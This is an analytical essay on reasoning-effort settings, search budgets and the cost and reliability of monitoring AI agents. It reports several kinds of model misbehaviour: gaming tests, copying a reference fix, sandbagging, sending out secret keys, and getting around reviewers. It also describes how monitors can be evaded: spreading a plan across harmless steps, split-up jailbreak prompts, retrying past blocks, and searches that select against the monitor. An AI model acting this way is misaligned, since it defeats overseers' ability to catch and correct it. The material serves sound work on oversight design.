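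Laddering achieved most of the success of two expensive attempts for 63% of the price. This claim is more convincing than the stronger claim that laddering beats high effort outright.

This depends on a reliable check. Suppose low effort solves 70% of tasks and high effort solves those and half of the rest, for a total of 85%. With a perfect check, the ladder also reaches 85%. Now suppose the check accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The ladder stops with a wrong answer on 6% of tasks, half of which high effort would have solved, so its accuracy falls to 82%. Rejecting correct answers doesn't reduce accuracy in this example, but the deployer pays for high effort on another 7% of tasks.

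Good checks are hard to write, even for specialists. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built hidden tests for 23 tasks in which agents revived old software or built engineering programs from a specification. They found 28 defects in their own tests. Of these, 24 made the tests reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

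In one of the two false acceptances, the test gave full marks to a 134-line program that was supposed to simulate fluid flow. The program instead evaluated formulas printed in the task's specification and reported an error measure of zero, which the test accepted without checking. In a ladder, a defect like this would end the search at the cheap level with a worthless result. The audit's tally of 28 defects isn't a rate, so a deployer can't use it in the calculation above.

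Without a check, a deployer could ask the model to choose its own effort level from the task description. Sun and colleagues tried this, prompting the model to choose the lowest level likely to succeed. Its choices had no consistent advantage over levels assigned at random.

### Where more effort did not help

Extra reasoning can do harm by taking time. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three models in live matches of the video game League of Legends, which continues while the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high. From low to high effort, its average delay per request rose from 7.5 to 16.7 seconds, and its average number of turns per task fell from 44 to 27. High effort didn't beat low effort for any of the three models. The delay may explain GPT-6 Astra's lower score at high effort, but with one run per task, a difference of three tasks could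 also be luck.

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests physical reasoning by showing models seven pictures from inside a simulated apparatus and asking which hidden controls produced the changes at each of six steps. On the same 200 questions, going from low to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Time doesn't explain this result. The effect also varied by apparatus for Sol, whose accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on one with pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on one with stressed transparent material, although each of these had only ten questions.

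A third result is much weaker than it looks. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced two older open models to reason for set lengths on 60 AIME problems. The better model's accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000, a difference of about half a problem. They also report that between those two lengths, 79 answers changed from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of 55 correct answers, but the model had only about 33 correct answers at 12,000 tokens. The counts don't fit the accuracy figures unless they cover many more runs than the paper describes.

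### The controls on offer

Anthropic's *Effort* documentation lists five levels for its newest models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. It calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A lower level leads Claude to reason less and make fewer and shorter tool calls, but it can still use a lot of tokens on a hard problem. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at high, because gains above that level are uneven. It advises developers to test several levels on their own tasks.

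OpenAI offers similar levels and, on some models, "none" and "minimal". GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't accept "none", so callers can't choose it to save money and end up paying more, as happened with Luna. A separate setting switches between a standard mode and a pro mode. Pro mode does more work on each request, and OpenAI bills the caller for all of it. Google's Gemini models have a control named thinkingLevel, according to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the documentation for a software library that translates a single scale into each provider's settings.

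Developers build these levels in different ways. Sun and colleagues explain that Qwen3 enforces its budgets by interrupting the reasoning, while Kimi K3's training penalized attempts that went over a token budget. A "high" setting may therefore work very differently in two models.

The level a request runs at can also change even if the caller doesn't change the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, whereas earlier Opus models defaulted to high, so a program that never sets the level drops one level when its owner upgrades. Vercel says its gateway, which forwards requests to many providers, may change "max" to "xhigh".

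To set a firm limit, a caller has to cap the number of tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI both let callers set a maximum for each response, which covers hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. If the model reaches OpenAI's cap while it is still reasoning, the caller may pay for thousands of tokens and receive no answer. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting. It also offers a tool that counts a request's input tokens in advance, so callers can predict that part of the bill.

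An agent's run can contain hundreds of responses, so a cap on each response doesn't limit the run as a whole. LangChain's *output config* page, a reference for developers who use Claude through its software, lists a trial feature that sets a token budget for an entire task, but the budget is only advisory. The firm limits on a run usually come from the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. The SWE-Bench Pro harness in Sun and colleagues' study allowed 250 model calls, 60 seconds per shell command and $5 per run. A harness can also limit how many agents run at once.

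Other limits apply to a whole account. Providers typically restrict how many requests or tokens an account may use per minute, and many let the owner set a monthly spending limit. For long tasks, a caller can often submit a background job and collect the answer later, which lets the user do other things in the meantime but doesn't shorten the work.

Limits don't always hold. Yu's harness checked the time before each request and each action but did not interrupt one in progress, so a run could exceed its time limit by the length of one request, which can be long. In Liu and colleagues' tests, single turns by GLM-5.3 Flash lasted up to half an hour. Their early runs with this model had no output cap because their software put the cap in a field that the provider accepted but silently ignored. Deployers can test a limit by sending a request that should hit it.

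The table shows what the common limits bound. "Partly" means that a limit usually reduces a quantity without setting a maximum for it.

| Limit | Computation | Delay | Selection pressure | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort level | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Token cap per response | Yes, for that response's output | Partly | No | No |
| Time limit on a run | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
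| Background job | No | No | No | No |
| Spending cap on a run | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Account rate limit | Yes, per minute | No, and it can add delay | No | No |
| Cap on tool calls | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, in number |
| Cap on parallel agents | Partly | No, and it can add delay | Partly | Partly |
| Cap on candidates | Partly | Partly | Yes, for one round of best-of-*n* | No |

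A cap on the number of actions doesn't limit how much harm each one can do. An agent with ten tool calls left can still delete a database with one of them. To prevent that, deployers have to restrict which tools the agent may use or have a person approve certain actions.

### What a token cap leaves open

Selection pressure depends on how many candidates the scorer compares, not on how long they are. Suppose a deployer allows 100,000 output tokens per request. A system that uses them to write ten answers of 10,000 tokens each applies up to 1.4 nats of pressure, while one that writes a hundred answers of 1,000 tokens each applies up to 3.6 nats. When prices fall by half, the same spending cap allows two hundred candidates instead of a hundred.

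Some candidates can be generated without using tokens. AlphaEvolve's models wrote programs that searched through mathematical objects on their own. A program that scores a million independent random objects and keeps the best applies about 12.8 nats of optimization, and only writing the program uses tokens.

A cap on candidates deals with this more directly, and a deployer can choose its value with a method such as HedgeTune. But an agent can write ten drafts within a single attempt, run the tests on each and submit the best, and the harness will count only one candidate. Limiting how often an agent may see a score would prevent this, though it would also make honest debugging harder, since programmers have good reasons to run their tests repeatedly.

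### Many requests from one caller

A caller can get around a limit on each request by combining requests. In the earlier example, the scorer gives its highest scores to a worthless 5% of answers, and the best number of candidates was four. Suppose a service limits each request to four candidates and returns the best one. If a caller sends the same request 50 times and keeps the answer that the same scorer ranks highest, that answer is the best of 200, and the chance that it is worthless rises from 19% to more than 99.9%.

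The caller may well have a better scorer than the service does, in which case the extra search could be useful, but the service can't easily tell. A rate limit of 60 requests a minute would delay this caller by less than a minute, and a lower one would inconvenience customers sending unrelated requests. A caller can also get around an account limit by opening several accounts.

Callers can extend a serial search in a similar way. By default, OpenAI carries the available reasoning from earlier turns of a GPT-5.6 conversation into the next turn, so a caller who reaches the token cap on one response can repeatedly ask the model to continue. A token budget for the whole conversation would prevent this, unless the caller starts a new conversation and pastes in the old results.

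### When a cap cuts off the checking

Lowering the search budget reduces useful work as well as gaming. In Sun and colleagues' data, low effort would have prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's copying from the reference fix, but Claude Sonnet 5 did only about half as much checking at its lowest effort level as at its highest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip searches or checks, or to stop early, when it runs at low effort with long agent prompts. A deployer who sets a low level to save money may not notice the missing checks, because an unchecked answer can look the same as a checked one.

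A tight cap can also make a capable agent look incapable. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, GLM-5.3 Flash had to build a program that simulates electronic circuits. With a limit of 100 turns it got none of ten test circuits right, and with 200 turns it passed. On another task, building a program that designs logic circuits, it still failed when the limit was doubled. Nobody could have told from the two failures at the lower limit which task it would pass with more turns.

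Giving checks their own budget avoids part of this problem. Suppose a deployer allows $1 per request, and generating a candidate costs 2 cents while checking it thoroughly costs 3 cents. With a single shared budget, the system could spend the whole dollar on 50 unchecked candidates. Setting aside 60 cents for checks leaves enough to generate 20 candidates and check each one. Agents that change files or move money also need a reserve because a run that reaches its cap halfway through a job may leave the work in a worse state than before it started.

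## How monitoring costs grow with the search

A monitoring budget must grow with the search it covers, at a rate that depends on what the monitor reads. In a simple hypothetical model, an agent writes 1,000 tokens at each step and returns a 1,000-token answer. The table shows how many tokens the monitor reads.

| What the monitor reads | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the returned answer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
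| Each step once | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Each step and the five before it | 45,000 | 585,000 | 6.0 million |
| The whole history, at every tenth step | 10,000 | 550,000 | 50.5 million |
| The whole history, at every step | 55,000 | 5.05 million | 500.5 million |

### From one answer to the whole history

Reading only the returned answer takes little work, but it doesn't show much about how the system found it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol copied the official fix out of a project's history, and a monitor with access only to the submitted code could not have distinguished that fix from an original one.

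A monitor that reads each step once adds a constant percentage to the cost of writing. If reading a token costs a tenth as much as writing it, monitoring adds 10% at any length. The percentage is the same for a parallel search, because 64 candidates cost 64 times as much as one both to write and to read. It can be large. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, warn that using a comparably capable language model to check every interaction could double the cost.

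Some misbehaviour is recognisable only when read alongside earlier steps, so a deployer may want the monitor to reread everything each time the agent acts. If the agent writes 1,000 tokens per step, the monitor reads *k* thousand tokens at step *k*, and 1,000 × *m*(*m* + 1)/2 over *m* steps. For 100 steps, that is 5.05 million tokens, about 50 times what the agent wrote.

Monitoring looks less expensive when compared with the agent's whole bill, because the agent usually rereads its own history too. Over the same 100 steps, the agent receives 4.95 million tokens of earlier output, so a monitor with the same prices would roughly double the input bill. Prompt caching reduces both costs. If text the monitor has already processed costs a tenth as much as new text, the monitor's 5.05 million tokens cost as much as 595,000 new ones. The cost still grows quadratically. With the same discount, 1,000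 steps cost as much as 51 million new tokens, 86 times the figure for 100 steps.

A monitor that is given only a window of recent steps avoids this growth, and in one experiment the window did not reduce accuracy. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on recorded coding-agent runs, some of which go wrong at a known step, for example when the agent sends secret keys to an outside server. The monitor it studied most was a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. On a set of 1,278 runs, the judge caught 58% of the bad ones when given only the current step, 62% when also given the previous five, and 60% when given everything. The average time per check rose from 510 to 710 and then 850 milliseconds.

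These differences in accuracy are small enough to be mostly chance, so the experiment shows only that the full history didn't help. The runs also lasted at most 20 steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, an agent could spread an unauthorized plan over steps that look harmless one at a time. People already attack chatbots this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through the functions of a computer program and asked the model to put them together.

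Another compromise is to reread the whole history every tenth step, which cuts the reading by about nine-tenths but lets the agent take up to nine steps between checks.

### False alarms across candidates

Monitors also flag harmless work. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless candidates, and a person reviews every request with at least one flagged candidate. If the flags are independent, the share of harmless requests that need review is 1 − 0.995<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* candidates. The same arithmetic makes rare defects common in a search. With 16 candidates, 7.7% of harmless requests need review, and with 64, 27.4% do.

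For a service with 10,000 harmless requests a day and three minutes per review, one candidate per request produces 50 alarms a day, which take 2.5 hours to review. With 64 candidates per request, there are 2,740 alarms, which take 137 hours. Reviews of long agent runs would probably take longer than three minutes each.

In practice, alarms are unlikely to be independent. A question about pesticides might set off a chemical-weapons monitor on nearly every candidate, while a question about poetry sets it off on none. If the candidates for a request always all raise an alarm or all raise none, the rate stays at 0.5% for any *n*. Most systems probably fall between 0.5% and 27.4% at 64 candidates, and a deployer can find out where theirs falls by counting flags per request.

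The deployer could instead raise the monitor's alarm threshold so that only 0.5% of harmless requests need a review at every *n*, but the monitor would then miss more misbehavior. Suppose its scores for harmless candidates are normally distributed, and its scores for misbehaving ones have the same distribution shifted up by four standard deviations, which would make it a good monitor.

| Candidates per request | False alarms allowed per candidate | Misbehaving candidates caught |
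|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 92% |
| 16 | 0.031% | 72% |
| 64 | 0.0078% | 59% |

At 64 candidates, the monitor misses 41% of misbehaving candidates instead of 8%. If several candidates in a pool misbehave, the monitor has several chances to catch one, so the higher miss rate matters most when misbehaviour is rare.

Rare misbehaviour also makes most alarms false, even without a search. On 216 runs that Felicia and colleagues kept separate from their development data, the judge caught 95.4% of bad runs and flagged 5.6% of clean ones. They calculate that if 8.1% of all runs are bad, as in their larger test collection, 60% of alarms are genuine. With the same monitor and one bad run in a thousand, fewer than 2% would be genuine, or about 59 false alarms for every real one. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since the same judge flagged 36.4% of the clean runs in the larger collection of 1,278.

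### Cascades

A cascade saves money by running a cheap screen on everything and a strong monitor only where the screen is unsure. The average cost per item is

cost = *c*<sub>screen</sub> + α*c*<sub>strong</sub>,

where α is the share of items that the screen escalates. In StepShield, the screen is a list of 847 text patterns that suggest a security problem, and running it costs practically nothing. It settled 74.2% of steps by itself, so α was 25.8%. The judge costs $0.30 per thousand steps, and the cascade therefore costs about $0.08.

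The saving came with a large loss of quality. The cascade caught 75.9% of bad runs and flagged 44.4% of clean ones, compared with 95.4% and 5.6% for the judge alone. When the cascade flagged a bad run, its alarm came within three steps of the start of the violation only 40% of the time, compared with 89% for the judge. Most of its other alarms came too early, on harmless steps that happened to match a pattern.

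This happens because the patterns could clear or flag a step on their own, and the steps they flagged never went to the judge. Used alone, the patterns flagged 77.8% of clean runs, and many of those false alarms remained in the cascade's results. If a screen can only clear an item or escalate it, the strong monitor can overrule any false alarm.

The strong monitor can't catch misbehavior that the screen has cleared. If the screen escalates 95% of misbehaving items and the strong monitor catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90% of the total. Deployers therefore tend to set the screen to escalate more items, which raises α and the cost.

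A more expensive monitor isn't necessarily better. When Felicia and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Claude Opus 4 as the judge, it caught slightly fewer bad runs, flagged the same share of clean ones and cost 50 times as much. Both models are old now, but the comparison still suggests testing a strong monitor before paying for it.

### When one flag escalates the whole request

With a search, the formula also depends on how much of the request a flag escalates. Suppose the screen flags each candidate independently with probability 5.5%, and one flag sends the entire request to the strong monitor so that it can compare all the candidates. With *n* candidates per request, the strong monitor reads a share 1 − 0.945<sup>*n*</sup> of requests in full. That is 5.5% with one candidate, 20% with four, 60% with 16 and 97% with 64, at which point the cascade saves almost nothing.

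Long agent runs have the same problem. At StepShield's escalation rate of 25.8% per step, the screen has a 98% chance of escalating at least one step in a 13-step run.

Sending only the flagged candidates keeps the strong monitor's share at 5.5%, or between three and four candidates out of 64. But the strong monitor then has no way to distinguish an isolated oddity from one of many similar attempts. A reasonable but untested compromise is to send each flagged candidate with a short record of the others, such as their number, their scores and how many were flagged. That adds perhaps a few hundred tokens instead of 60 full candidates.

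If the screen's flags are correlated and cluster in a few requests, fewer requests escalate and the cascade keeps more of its saving.

### What deployed classifiers cost

The best public figures on monitoring costs come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original version, in which one classifier reads the user's prompt and another scores the reply after every token, stopping it once the score crosses a threshold. Together they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

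Classifying the reply separately from the prompt left a weakness. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless when classified without the prompt. The researchers replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, and then looked for ways to reduce the compute it needed.

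| System | Cost of the classifiers (earlier pair = 100) | Refusals in production | Serious weaknesses found by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe as the screen | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

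The cascade formula explains the last step well. In the two-stage version, the screen was a language model that cost about a third as much as the strong classifier, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. Each exchange therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as a full reading. The screen accounted for 77% of that cost, so escalating less would have saved little.

The final version instead uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations (internal numbers) a model already computes as it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Since the probe needs almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic is escalated, the formula gives a cost of 0.055, an eightfold reduction from 0.43. They report the same reduction.

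Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The same classifier would account for a smaller percentage of a larger model's running cost. In earlier research, Anthropic found that a method adding only one layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier with about 25% overhead, although nobody had yet tried to attack that method directly.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the earlier pair in the table, and the two middle systems refused less often than the final one. The counts of serious weaknesses are too small to rank the last three systems.

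In a search, a probe that runs alongside every candidate adds the same small share of computation however many candidates there are. But if one flag stops the whole request and flags are independent, a flag rate of 0.05% per exchange would stop about 3% of requests with 64 candidates. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through an API can't add its own. These classifiers look for dangerous information, so their results don't show how much computation a monitor would need to catch an agent that exceeds its instructions.

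### Google's probes

Google has also put probes into production with Gemini, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe classifies prompts with very high or very low scores and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe passed on 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash, so the cascade costs about a twelfth as much as checking every prompt with Flash. Another setting reported in the paper cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash and still had a lower test loss.

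These probes read only the prompt. All candidates for a request share the same prompt, so neither the compute this check needs nor its false-alarm rate grows with the search. The check also can't detect anything that goes wrong during the search.

The paper's main difficulty, which is relevant to long searches, was that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. If a probe averages its score over all tokens, a few suspicious lines in a very long text barely change the result. Kramár and colleagues did better with a design that keeps the highest score each part of the probe gives to any token. Training directly on long texts would also have worked, but at more than ten times the training cost. Neither the new design nor the cascade did much against attackers who adapted to the monitor.

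### OpenAI's monitoring of agents

OpenAI watches its own agents with much more expensive monitors. It has said it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs that an agent is acting against its instructions. At the time, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and it read the full conversation, including tool calls and the chain of thought. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. That is quick for human review, but an agent that acts every 15 seconds can take another 120 steps in that time.

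Outside researchers estimated that coverage was lower. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined what share of agents' work the monitors covered and whether an agent could disable them. The staff had access to OpenAI's code and the monitors' prompts. METR estimated that the monitors covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

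The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because coding traffic is only part of what agents do. METR's estimate also describes the system on and before July 21, while OpenAI was expanding it. The exercise also found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

Gaps in monitoring matter more when a task uses many agents. If each of 20 agents independently had a 94% chance of being monitored, all 20 would be monitored in only 29% of tasks. In practice, gaps probably occur with particular tools or setups, so some teams would be fully monitored and others not at all.

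In September 2026 OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to customers. It covers all tool-using inference in GPT-6 Astra's external deployment, "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model. OpenAI gives no number, so outsiders can't compare the overhead with Anthropic's 1%. Inside OpenAI, the same kind of monitoring pages people who can stop a workload, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

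Customers bear part of the burden of false alarms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. Through the API, the task stops. OpenAI doesn't publish how often this happens. Longer runs probably trigger more false alarms, since each step gives the monitor another chance to raise one.

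OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers, shows that coverage depends on how a program calls the model. The monitor can stop a conversation only if the program uses one of the features that let OpenAI recognise later requests as part of it. Without them, a request on the newer Responses API can raise an alert but can't trigger an automatic stop. The system doesn't cover requests through the older Chat Completions API, so it can cover "all" of Astra's tool use only if Astra doesn't use tools through that API.

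Monitoring may miss a caller who gets around a per-request limit by sending the same request 50 times, because a monitor that can't connect the requests processes them as unrelated.

### Anthropic's monitoring of agents

Anthropic also monitors its own agents. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews work without delaying it, from interventions that block an action. These interventions include sandboxes (environments that keep an agent from affecting anything outside them), classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes.

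In October, METR did a fairly light review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that the minor changes METR made after Anthropic's feedback did not alter its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

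A review on these terms can examine a company's reasoning, but it can't independently measure how much misbehaviour the monitors miss. A low computing cost or a high coverage figure doesn't show how much they miss either.

### Matching the monitor to the search

None of these sources gives a monitoring plan for systems that search on every request. Some of their advice applies directly. Several other measures, based on the simple model, would need testing.

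The easiest of these measures is to record how many candidates each request generated, how they scored and how many the monitor flagged. A reviewer who sees only the returned answer can't tell whether it was the best of four or the best of a thousand. The record takes almost no storage and allows a better alarm rule than reviewing every request that has even one flag.

Suppose the monitor keeps its ordinary threshold, with 0.5% false alarms per candidate, and a request with 64 candidates goes to a person only if the monitor flags at least three of them. If false alarms are independent, 0.4% of harmless requests go to a person, compared with 27.4% under the single-flag rule. If a tenth of the candidates in a request misbehave and the monitor catches 92% of those, the three-flag rule catches about 95% of such requests.

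It would catch only about 4% of requests with exactly one misbehaving candidate. The deployer should therefore check the returned answer separately, at the ordinary threshold, which adds at most another 0.5% of false alarms. A single bad candidate that the search discards is likely to go unnoticed, but it does no harm unless it acted on something outside the sandbox. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a harmless question about pesticides could still produce dozens of flags.

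A deployer should also audit requests with large search budgets separately. Suppose 99% of requests use one candidate and 1% use a thousand. The large searches produce 91% of all candidates, but a random sample of 300 requests would contain only about three of them. The top-ranked defect from the earlier example, present in 0.1% of candidates, would reach the user in 63% of the large searches but only 0.7% of all requests. A sample of 300 large searches would reveal the problem. This proposal is also an inference, and it requires the deployer to know each request's budget, including any search the caller runs.

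Checking actions before they take effect has more direct support. OpenAI warns in its documentation that its asynchronous monitor may flag an action only after it is complete, and that stopping the request doesn't undo the action. It advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Felicia and colleagues require the monitors in their tests to judge each proposed step before the agent carries it out.

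Checking all 100 steps of a task this way would add 71 seconds, since their judge takes 0.71 seconds per check with a five-step window. If only five steps delete data, send messages or spend money, checking just those would add less than four seconds. Faster hardware could shorten these delays. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that their planned chip, which they have not yet manufactured, could return a small safety model's verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than a current Nvidia processor.

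A check at this point also takes the same amount of work however many alternatives the system considered. If an agent drafts 64 versions of a command and runs one, the monitor has to check only that one. This works as long as the drafts have no effects themselves. If each alternative is an agent that can send email, each needs its own checks.

The monitor has to raise the alarm at the right step. On the 216 separate runs, the median alarm from Felicia and colleagues' judge came exactly where the violation began, but on the larger set only 34% of its detections came within one step of that point. Someone also has to decide which actions count as irreversible, and a script that looks harmless can contain one. A sandbox is safer here because it blocks outside effects by default.

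Finally, the search should not optimize against the monitor by discarding flagged candidates and returning the best of the rest, even though this saves reviewers' time. Suppose 1% of candidates misbehave and always score highest. Without a monitor, a search over 64 candidates returns a misbehaving one in 47% of requests. A monitor that removes 92% of the misbehaving candidates lowers that to about 5%. But the monitor has already missed all the bad answers that remain, so running it again on the returned answers would find nothing.

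The deployer can keep most of the benefit by recording the discarded candidates and checking the returned answer with a second monitor that doesn't influence the selection. Ideally, the second monitor should make different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, so pairing a probe with a language model may work well.

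Automatic retries create the same problem one attempt at a time. If a monitor catches 92% of misbehaving attempts and a program tries again after each block, an agent that misbehaves every time has a 57% chance of getting past the monitor within ten attempts. OpenAI tells developers not to retry a blocked workflow automatically, and to have a person compare the agent's actions with the intended work. It also tests what its models do after an automatic reviewer rejects an action. A model fails if it retries a similar command or finds a way around the reviewer.

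## Whether longer reasoning is easier to monitor

A model that reasons for longer during a search writes more text and so has more chances to reveal what it is doing, but its monitor may have to find the revealing sentence among thousands of harmless ones. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents a large set of relevant tests from the research paper *Monitoring Monitorability*.

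Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what it is allowed to see. It depends on what the model writes and on how well the monitor reads it. The chain of thought doesn't have to record every step. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that multiplies long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the working.

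### How OpenAI measures it

The paper has 13 evaluations, which run in 24 environments and fall into three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the answer.
- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
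- Outcome-property evaluations concern behaviour that a separate grader can check reliably, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict the grader's verdict.

OpenAI scores the result with two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears a case that doesn't. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the simple form of the score as TPR × TNR. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because its TNR is 0, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

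Intervention evaluations need a correction, because a model may give the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model answers B in 20% of runs without a hint and in 60% of runs with a hint that points to B. Out of 100 hinted runs, 60 end in B, and the hint must have caused at least 40 of those. Suppose the monitor detects the hint's influence in 30 of the 60, for a TPR of 0.5. OpenAI divides this by the smallest share of B answers that the hint could have caused, (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.67, and caps the result at 1. The corrected TPR is 0.75. If the monitor also clears 90% of the hinted runs with other answers and 90% of the runs without a hint, the score is

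0.75 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.675.

This correction may overstate the detection rate because it assumes that all 30 detections fall among the 40 runs where the hint changed the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the corrected TPR is an upper limit and derives a lower limit. In the example, 20 of the detections could belong to runs that would have ended in B anyway, which leaves only 10 for the other 40. The monitor could therefore have caught between 25% and 75% of the answers that the hint caused.

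Chance can also distort the score. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. The original method kept every problem with a measured effect above zero, which happens about half the time even when the change has no effect. Guan and colleagues traced one false alarm to this. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run, when the model was hardly sandbagging. Their revised method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the change had a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score. Using the same runs for both would create another winner's curse, because the luck that made a problem qualify would also raise its score.

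Even a monitor that scores 0.81, with a TPR and a TNR of 0.9, would still raise mostly false alarms where misbehaviour is rare.

### What longer chains added

In OpenAI's tests, models that thought longer were generally easier to monitor. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and answers in almost every setting. The weakest results came from Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

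A later experiment tested the opposite change. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to reason more briefly. They had another model rate whether the reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer and whether an unaided person could understand it. After 200 training steps, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on GPQA Diamond and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME. These ratings measure completeness and clarity, which are related to catching misbehaviour but easier to judge.

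OpenAI got longer reasoning by raising the effort level, which changes how a model works as well as how much it writes. The result is good evidence that more effort makes a model easier to monitor, but weaker evidence that longer reasoning does so by itself.

### Three ways to buy better oversight

OpenAI describes three ways to spend computation on oversight. The costs below use made-up prices.

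A deployer can replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. To test this, OpenAI built a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and compared them at equal ability in mathematics, science and programming. A smaller model at higher reasoning effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and the small loss of ability that come with the switch.

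Suppose the large model writes 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs 2 cents, and the smaller one writes 12,000 tokens at $2 per million, which costs 2.4 cents. A monitor that reads at $0.50 per million tokens adds 0.1 cents in the first case and 0.6 cents in the second. The total rises from 2.1 to 3 cents, and more than half of the increase is the monitor's reading. The deployer pays this 0.9-cent tax on every request, and the user waits two minutes instead of 20 seconds if both models write 100 tokens a second. OpenAI's comparison leaves out this delay. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

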